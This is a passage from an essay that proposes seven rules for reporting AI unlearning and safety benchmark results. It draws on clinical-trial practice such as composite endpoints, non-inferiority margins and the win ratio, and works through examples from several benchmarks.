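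The US drug regulator, the FDA, covers similar ground in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). It considers an analysis of a composite's components always necessary, and it describes two alternatives to an ordinary composite. With co-primary endpoints, a drug has to succeed on each of two outcomes separately. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. With a multi-component endpoint, the same patient has to meet several criteria. A transplant of insulin-producing cells, for example, might count as a success only in patients who have normal long-term blood sugar and no more attacks of low blood sugar.

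Both alternatives have equivalents in AI evaluation. An evaluator can set separate minimums for harm removal and retained capability instead of averaging them, or can count the answers that are both safe and useful. Requiring success on both outcomes reduces statistical power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64% chance of success on both.

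*The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes* (Hussein, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared eight guidance documents. All eight tell trialists to define outcomes in advance, but only three require a separate analysis of a composite outcome's components.

### How far trialists comply

*Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found that 49 of 76 trials with a composite outcome (65%) listed every component in the table of results, and only 40 (53%) called the outcome a composite. Reporting was worst for outcomes measured in days, such as ventilator-free days (the number of days a patient is alive and breathing without a machine). Only 53% of these trials listed the components, and 31% used the word "composite". Readers can easily mistake such an outcome, or an AI score with a name like "model utility", for a single measurement.

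Clinical researchers also change their trials' planned outcomes. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, 40% had. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Researchers could detect these changes only because the trials had protocols, and readers can't make the same check on an AI paper without a dated plan.

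Trial standards have begun to appear in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign who gets access to an AI system. They include confidence intervals, sensitivity analyses and a stricter threshold for statistical significance (0.005) for new claims. The guidelines cover the effects of AI on people but not benchmark tests of models.

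The seven rules in the table are proposals for those tests, not existing standards. The second column shows what each one borrows.

| Proposed rule | Existing practice it builds on |
|---|---|
| 1. Report every component with its interval, beside an untouched, a retrained, an always-refusing and a collapsed model | Trial guidance on components |
| 2. Fix the components, weights and formula beforehand, and show the ranking under alternatives | Trial protocols and sensitivity analyses |
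| 3. Derive a non-inferiority margin for capability from the intended use, and add a test that nobody announced | Non-inferiority trials |
| 4. Count the answers that are both safe and useful | Multi-component endpoints |
| 5. Report collapse as its own category | K-Bench's label for collapsed agents |
| 6. Show results at several strengths of the intervention, and disclose how the researchers chose the final version | Trade-off curves and disclosures in some AI papers |
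| 7. Compare models answer by answer in a fixed order of importance, and show what decided each comparison | The win ratio |

### Rule 1: components beside reference models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the reference models matter. The benchmark compares ten unlearning methods on a model that takes images as well as text. Its overall score is the arithmetic mean of forget quality, model utility and robustness to attempts to recover the forgotten information. The last column adds the harmonic mean of the same three components.

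| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Overall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gradient difference) | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.318 |
| Retrained reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
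| Untouched model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |

In the last two rows, the untouched model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0.622, and the ideal result is only 0.016 higher. Without those rows, 0.647 would look like a fair success on a scale from 0 to 1. On forget quality, the untouched model and the ideal result differ by 0.009, so this component hardly distinguishes a model that learned the facts from one that never saw them.

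Chen and colleagues also tested the individual metrics, and their results suggest a reason. Two of the tests in the forget quality score, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice, were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing models trained on the facts from models trained without them (AUC 0.63 and 0.60). BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was the most reliable of the 13 metrics tested, but the forget quality score doesn't include it.

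The other two reference models show what score a useless model gets. A model that refuses everything gets 50 on the balanced refusal score, so 60 is a poor result. In SemEval, the gradient-ascent baseline unintentionally served as this kind of reference. The organisers published its score, which was higher than the fourth-place team's.

A developer could get around the rule by choosing weak references. A carelessly retrained model makes any intervention look close to ideal, and some collapsed models score worse than others. A developer could also produce narrow intervals by repeating only the unlearning step from a single starting model. Evaluators can limit this by building the reference models themselves, releasing them, and stating which sources of variation the intervals cover. For a large commercial model, nobody will pay for a retrained reference, so the evaluator has to estimate its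 score, as with the 28% expected of Zephyr on WMDP's cyber questions. Such an estimate can be disputed, but it leaves less room for argument than an empty row.

The components also need to be where readers will see them. Manyara and colleagues advise trialists to report them in the main text rather than in a supplement.

### Rule 2: a formula fixed in advance

OpenUnlearning's developers published two rankings, and only because of this do readers know that the last-placed method moved to first when one component was left out of the score. Open-MMUnlearning's ranking is similarly sensitive to how scores are combined. GD leads MIP-Editor by 0.064 on forget quality but trails it by 0.051 on utility and 0.013 on robustness, so the two tie under equal weights. Shifting any weight from utility to forgetting puts GD ahead, and the reverse shift puts MIP-Editor ahead. Under the harmonic mean, GD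 falls to fifth of the ten methods. Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the formula.

Researchers who can choose among many formulas after seeing the results will usually find one that favours their method. According to the FDA guidance, if a drug does nothing and trial investigators test ten independent outcomes in the usual way, they have about a 22% chance of finding a false benefit on at least one.

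Fixing the formula in advance is a weaker safeguard in AI research than in medicine. Trialists write their protocol before treating anyone, but an AI developer can run the whole benchmark privately, pick the formula that suits the results, and register it the next day. The safeguard works only if someone else applies the formula to data the developer hasn't seen, as SemEval's organisers did. Someone then has to compare the paper with the plan, as the 150 trial reports show.

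Developers could also pick alternative formulas that all happen to agree, but it is harder to cheat when reporting a range of weights. For SHA256 and AILS-NTUA in SemEval, one sentence can report the whole range: without any floor, AILS-NTUA leads if general knowledge counts for more than about 36% of the score.

### Rule 3: a margin for lost capability

In *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe a non-inferiority trial as a test of whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Investigators choose the margin beforehand from clinical considerations and earlier data. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within the margin.

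Suppose a model's accuracy on 14,000 questions falls from 62% to 61% after unlearning, and the margin is 1.5 points. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the loss is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 14,000 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 14,000) = 0.0058

or 0.58 percentage points. But both models answered the same questions, and most of the uncertainty disappears when the evaluator compares them question by question. Suppose that 4% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Then 350 answers went from right to wrong and 210 from wrong to right, a net loss of 140. With *d* as the share of answers that changed and Δ as the loss, the standard error is

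√((*d* − Δ²) / *n*) = √((0.04 − 0.0001) / 14,000) = 0.0017

| Analysis | Loss in points (95% interval) | Result with a margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) | Fails |
| Paired by question | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | Passes |

The first analysis finds no significant difference between the models but can't rule out an unacceptable loss. The second finds that unlearning did make the model worse, but by an acceptable amount. A paper that reports only whether the difference is significant would make the first result look acceptable and the second unacceptable. Pairing doesn't guarantee a pass. If more than about 9% of the answers had changed, the paired interval would also have extended past 1.5 points.

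These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of questions used to test one finished model. Estimating how the method would do on another starting model requires repeated training runs.

The margin has to be chosen for the model's intended use. For a company whose model answers 10,000 customer questions a day, 1.5 points could mean 150 more wrong answers daily, and the company can say whether that is tolerable. What is tolerable will differ between film recommendations and drug doses. SemEval's floor on the 7B model amounted to a margin of 12 points. A margin of 1.5 points would have excluded the winner, AILS-NTUA, which lost 5 points, and the runner-up, ZJUKLAB, which lost 2.3.

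The non-inferiority margin should apply to capability, not to the composite score. Hussein and colleagues note that non-inferiority on a composite is especially hard to interpret when the treatment affects the components differently, and an intervention that trades capability for safety always affects them differently.

Careless work makes this kind of test easier to pass. Dworkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a non-inferiority trial tend to push the result towards non-inferiority, because noise and mistakes blur real differences. An insensitive test can pass even a badly damaged model. The smaller SemEval model scored about 27% on MMLU before unlearning, so guessing every answer would lower its score by only about two points, which a three-point margin could allow. Pain researchers can guard against this by adding a placebo group, to check that the trial can tell an effective treatment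 from an ineffective one. The equivalent here is to test a deliberately damaged model as well, because if that model passes, the test can't detect lost capability.

Developers who know the capability test can protect their score on it and let everything else get worse. Teams in SemEval knew about the floor, and most entries scored above it, though the selection procedure could also explain this. An unannounced additional test is much harder to prepare for, and it can be small. Xu and colleagues used 50 everyday questions, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points on the difference. That is too wide to enforce a 1.5-point margin, but narrow enough to detect the 53-point drop in accuracy.

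A secret test also lets the evaluator cheat by choosing questions after seeing the entries. To prevent this, the evaluator can deposit a sealed copy of the questions before the deadline, then publish and retire them. Every comparison also has to be with the original model, because ten successive edits could each lose one point and pass when compared with the previous version, leaving the model ten points worse.

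### Rule 4: safe and useful in the same answer

Separate averages for safety and usefulness don't show whether the same answers were both safe and useful. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report the two together in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a trial published in October. They randomly assigned American adults to a basic chatbot or to one of two agents that help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. All three used the same underlying model. Three doctors rated 272 completed sessions. A session counted as reliable if every rating for safety and appropriateness was at least 4 out of 5, and as useful if the same was true for completeness and fit with the patient's needs. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

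| Session | Basic chatbot | Preparation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and useful | 42 (50.6%) | 122 (64.6%) |
| Reliable only | 32 (38.6%) | 45 (23.8%) |
| Useful only | 0 (0%) | 5 (2.6%) |
| Neither | 9 (10.8%) | 17 (9.0%) |
| All rated sessions | 83 | 189 |

The totals show that 88.4% of the agents' sessions were reliable and 67.2% were useful. From these totals alone, a reader can tell only that between 0% and 11.6% of sessions were useful but unreliable, the kind most likely to mislead a patient. The table gives the actual figure, 2.6%.

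Tan and colleagues conclude that the agents were more useful without compromising safety. The gain in usefulness is well supported, but the claim about safety needs a non-inferiority test, and the trial is too small to pass a strict one. The share of reliable sessions fell by 0.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval includes a fall of up to about 9 points. The agents had five useful but unreliable sessions and the comparison group had none. That difference could easily be chance, since the agents had more than twice as many sessions, but it could also be a real increase.

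In K-Bench, a joint count would have immediately shown that the "I don't know" method worked poorly on Llama, because at most 2% of its runs both finished properly and kept the secret.

The result depends on who judges usefulness. Patients in the trial also rated their sessions, and Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the patients' ratings and the doctors'. A company could report whichever looks better, or count a 3 out of 5 as good enough. Publishing the full spread of ratings from both groups would remove most of the temptation to do either.

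Results also depend on what evaluators count as one answer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems stage by stage and had each decision rated separately for medical validity and potential harm. In 55.2% of the cases from one hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the AI had made at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. A joint table of final diagnoses would have counted these cases as successes. For agents and long conversations, evaluators should therefore rate every step and judge the safety of the whole by its most harmful step.

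### Rule 5: collapse as its own category

The benchmark that put GD and MIP-Editor level gave SMFA an overall score of 0.546, or 84% of theirs. SMFA's accuracy was 0% on six of the seven general ability tests and 6% on the seventh. Gradient ascent also scored 0% on six of the seven, yet it has the highest robustness score of all ten methods, because nobody can recover a secret from a model that hardly answers. Chen and colleagues point this out for gradient ascent, but they still rank both methods alongside the others.

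SMFA may not have lost its abilities. One of the tests it failed uses yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model refused to answer or that the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. SMFA is trained on examples of refusal, and it still answered questions about people it was supposed to remember. The model would be useless to a user either way, but a developer would want to know which problem to fix. An average of 0.546 hides both the failure and its likely cause.

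Intensive care researchers face a similar problem in scoring deaths. About four fifths of the trials that counted days free of organ support gave patients who died a zero, the same score as survivors who needed support throughout. The other trials scored death as −1. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* describes this inconsistency as a significant barrier to comparing trials. Counting deaths separately avoids the problem, as counting collapses separately would for AI models.

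Any threshold for collapse encourages results just below it. Under K-Bench's rule, an agent that fails 49% of the time gets a normal score, so evaluators should print the failure rate next to the label and compare it with the untouched model's rate. A developer might also leave out the combinations of method and model that collapsed without saying so. To prevent this, the plan has to list every combination in advance, and the paper has to account for each one. The label can also be unfair to a rival's method if the evaluator adapted that method badly. Testing the same model outside the agent would show whether the method or the set-up caused the collapse.

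A report also needs a row for unfinished work that falls short of collapse. In the trial of visit-preparation agents, doctors rated only completed sessions, and roughly 42% of conversations stopped early in both groups. If the unfinished conversations count as not useful, the share of reliable and useful sessions falls to about 37% for the agents and 30% for the basic chatbot, and the agents' lead shrinks from 14 points to 7. That is probably too harsh, because some people will have stopped once they had what they wanted.

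### Rule 6: several strengths, and how the researchers chose

Researchers can run most interventions at different strengths, but a paper usually reports each method at only one. In OpenUnlearning, results at several strengths would have shown whether a gentler version of gradient difference had an acceptable privacy score.

Chen and colleagues disclose that they trained 150 configurations for Open-MMUnlearning and kept the version of each method with the highest average of forget quality and utility. They measured this on the same questions used for the final results, without a separate validation set, and say that the scores "may be optimistic". They advise readers not to make much of small differences.

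Readers can also see from the disclosure that the methods had unequal chances. MIP-Editor, UNDIAL and two others had 27 configurations each, GD had nine, and gradient ascent and a pruning method called MANU had three each. The best result from many tries is partly luck. If chance moved each result by a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 27 equally good configurations would look about 0.020 better than it is, and the best of three about 0.008. That difference of 0.012 is larger than the gap between first and third place.

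Researchers could fix most of this by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its results on another, and by giving every method the same number of tries or the same computing time.

The remaining ways to cheat involve the choice of settings. A developer can search finely around the best settings for their own method and only coarsely for rival methods. Publishing all the runs makes this visible, and inviting the inventors of the rival methods to suggest settings makes it harder. Strength is also set differently in different methods, for example by the learning rate in one and by the share of neurons removed in another. Curves are therefore comparable only if they plot capability against harm removed, as Chatthee and colleagues' do for image generators, rather than against the setting.

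### Rule 7: comparisons in order of importance

The win ratio could be adapted to compare two AI models on the same requests. For each request, if only one model gives a harmful answer, the other wins. Otherwise, if only one needlessly refuses, the other wins. If neither rule picks a winner, the evaluator could perhaps compare the quality of the answers.

SLIM and evolutionary merging, the two leading methods for blending models in Jeong and colleagues' tests, make a good example because their refusal rates differ on both harmful and harmless requests. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 requests of each kind. It assumes that SLIM refused every request that the evolutionary merge refused, plus some others, and that answering a harmful request always causes harm.

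| | 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 100 harmful, 900 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM wins, by avoiding a harmful answer | 115 | 23 |
| Evolutionary merging wins, by avoiding a needless refusal | 65 | 117 |
| Ties | 820 | 860 |
| Win difference for SLIM | +5.0% | −9.4% |

Harmful answers come first in the order, and SLIM gave fewer of them, but it loses the second comparison by a wide margin. As in medical trials, the order applies only within each comparison, so the more common error largely determines the total. A company could truthfully say that its comparison ranks safety first even if needless refusals decided most of the result.

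The rule therefore works only if the evaluator reports the wins for each level, so that readers can weigh them differently. The easiest way to manipulate the total is to change the mix of requests, as the table shows. An evaluator can also add an easy last level, such as politeness, that settles the ties, much as weight loss did in the DAPA-MI trial. Evaluators can fix the order and the mix beforehand, base the mix on real traffic, and repeat the calculation without the last level. This is still the least necessary of the seven rules, because a paper that already counts safe and useful answers, separately for harmful and harmless requests, gives readers most of the same information.

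### If a leaderboard needs one number

A leaderboard organiser could object that a table with seven kinds of result isn't a ranking. People visit leaderboards to find out which method is best, and programs that tune a method's settings need a single number to maximise. If the organisers don't provide one, readers will make up their own, probably worse.

The objection is valid but limited, and none of the rules forbids a composite score. Organisers can sort by one number and still print the components in the next columns. They can also include the reference models in the ranking, which takes almost no extra work once they have the results. In Open-MMUnlearning, the retrained model would rank fourth of twelve and the untouched model ninth, and visitors would see at once how little the scores separate the models.

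Reporting the component scores would also show that UNDIAL, ranked third, is slightly better on both forgetting and utility than MIP-Editor, which shares first place. MIP-Editor ranks higher only because of its robustness score, and the two highest robustness scores belong to gradient ascent and SMFA, the methods that scored zero on most general tests.

For many purposes, organisers can get a better single number by requiring each method to pass a non-inferiority test on capability, listing the collapsed ones separately, and ranking the rest by harm removal alone. Where a retrained reference exists, they should rank by closeness to it, so that a method can't gain by forgetting too much. Like co-primary endpoints in a drug trial, these rules require a method to succeed on both measures, so it can't rank higher by giving up more capability than the margin allows. K-Bench's second ranking already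 works roughly this way.

The drawback of this rule is that the ranking depends heavily on the margin. A method that narrowly misses it drops off the list, as FLAT did on Llama in K-Bench. Organisers can soften this by showing excluded methods below the line with the reason. They can also give methods the same rank when the difference between them is within the variation from repeated training. A tuning program can apply the same constraint by searching for the version that removes the most harm while staying within the margin.
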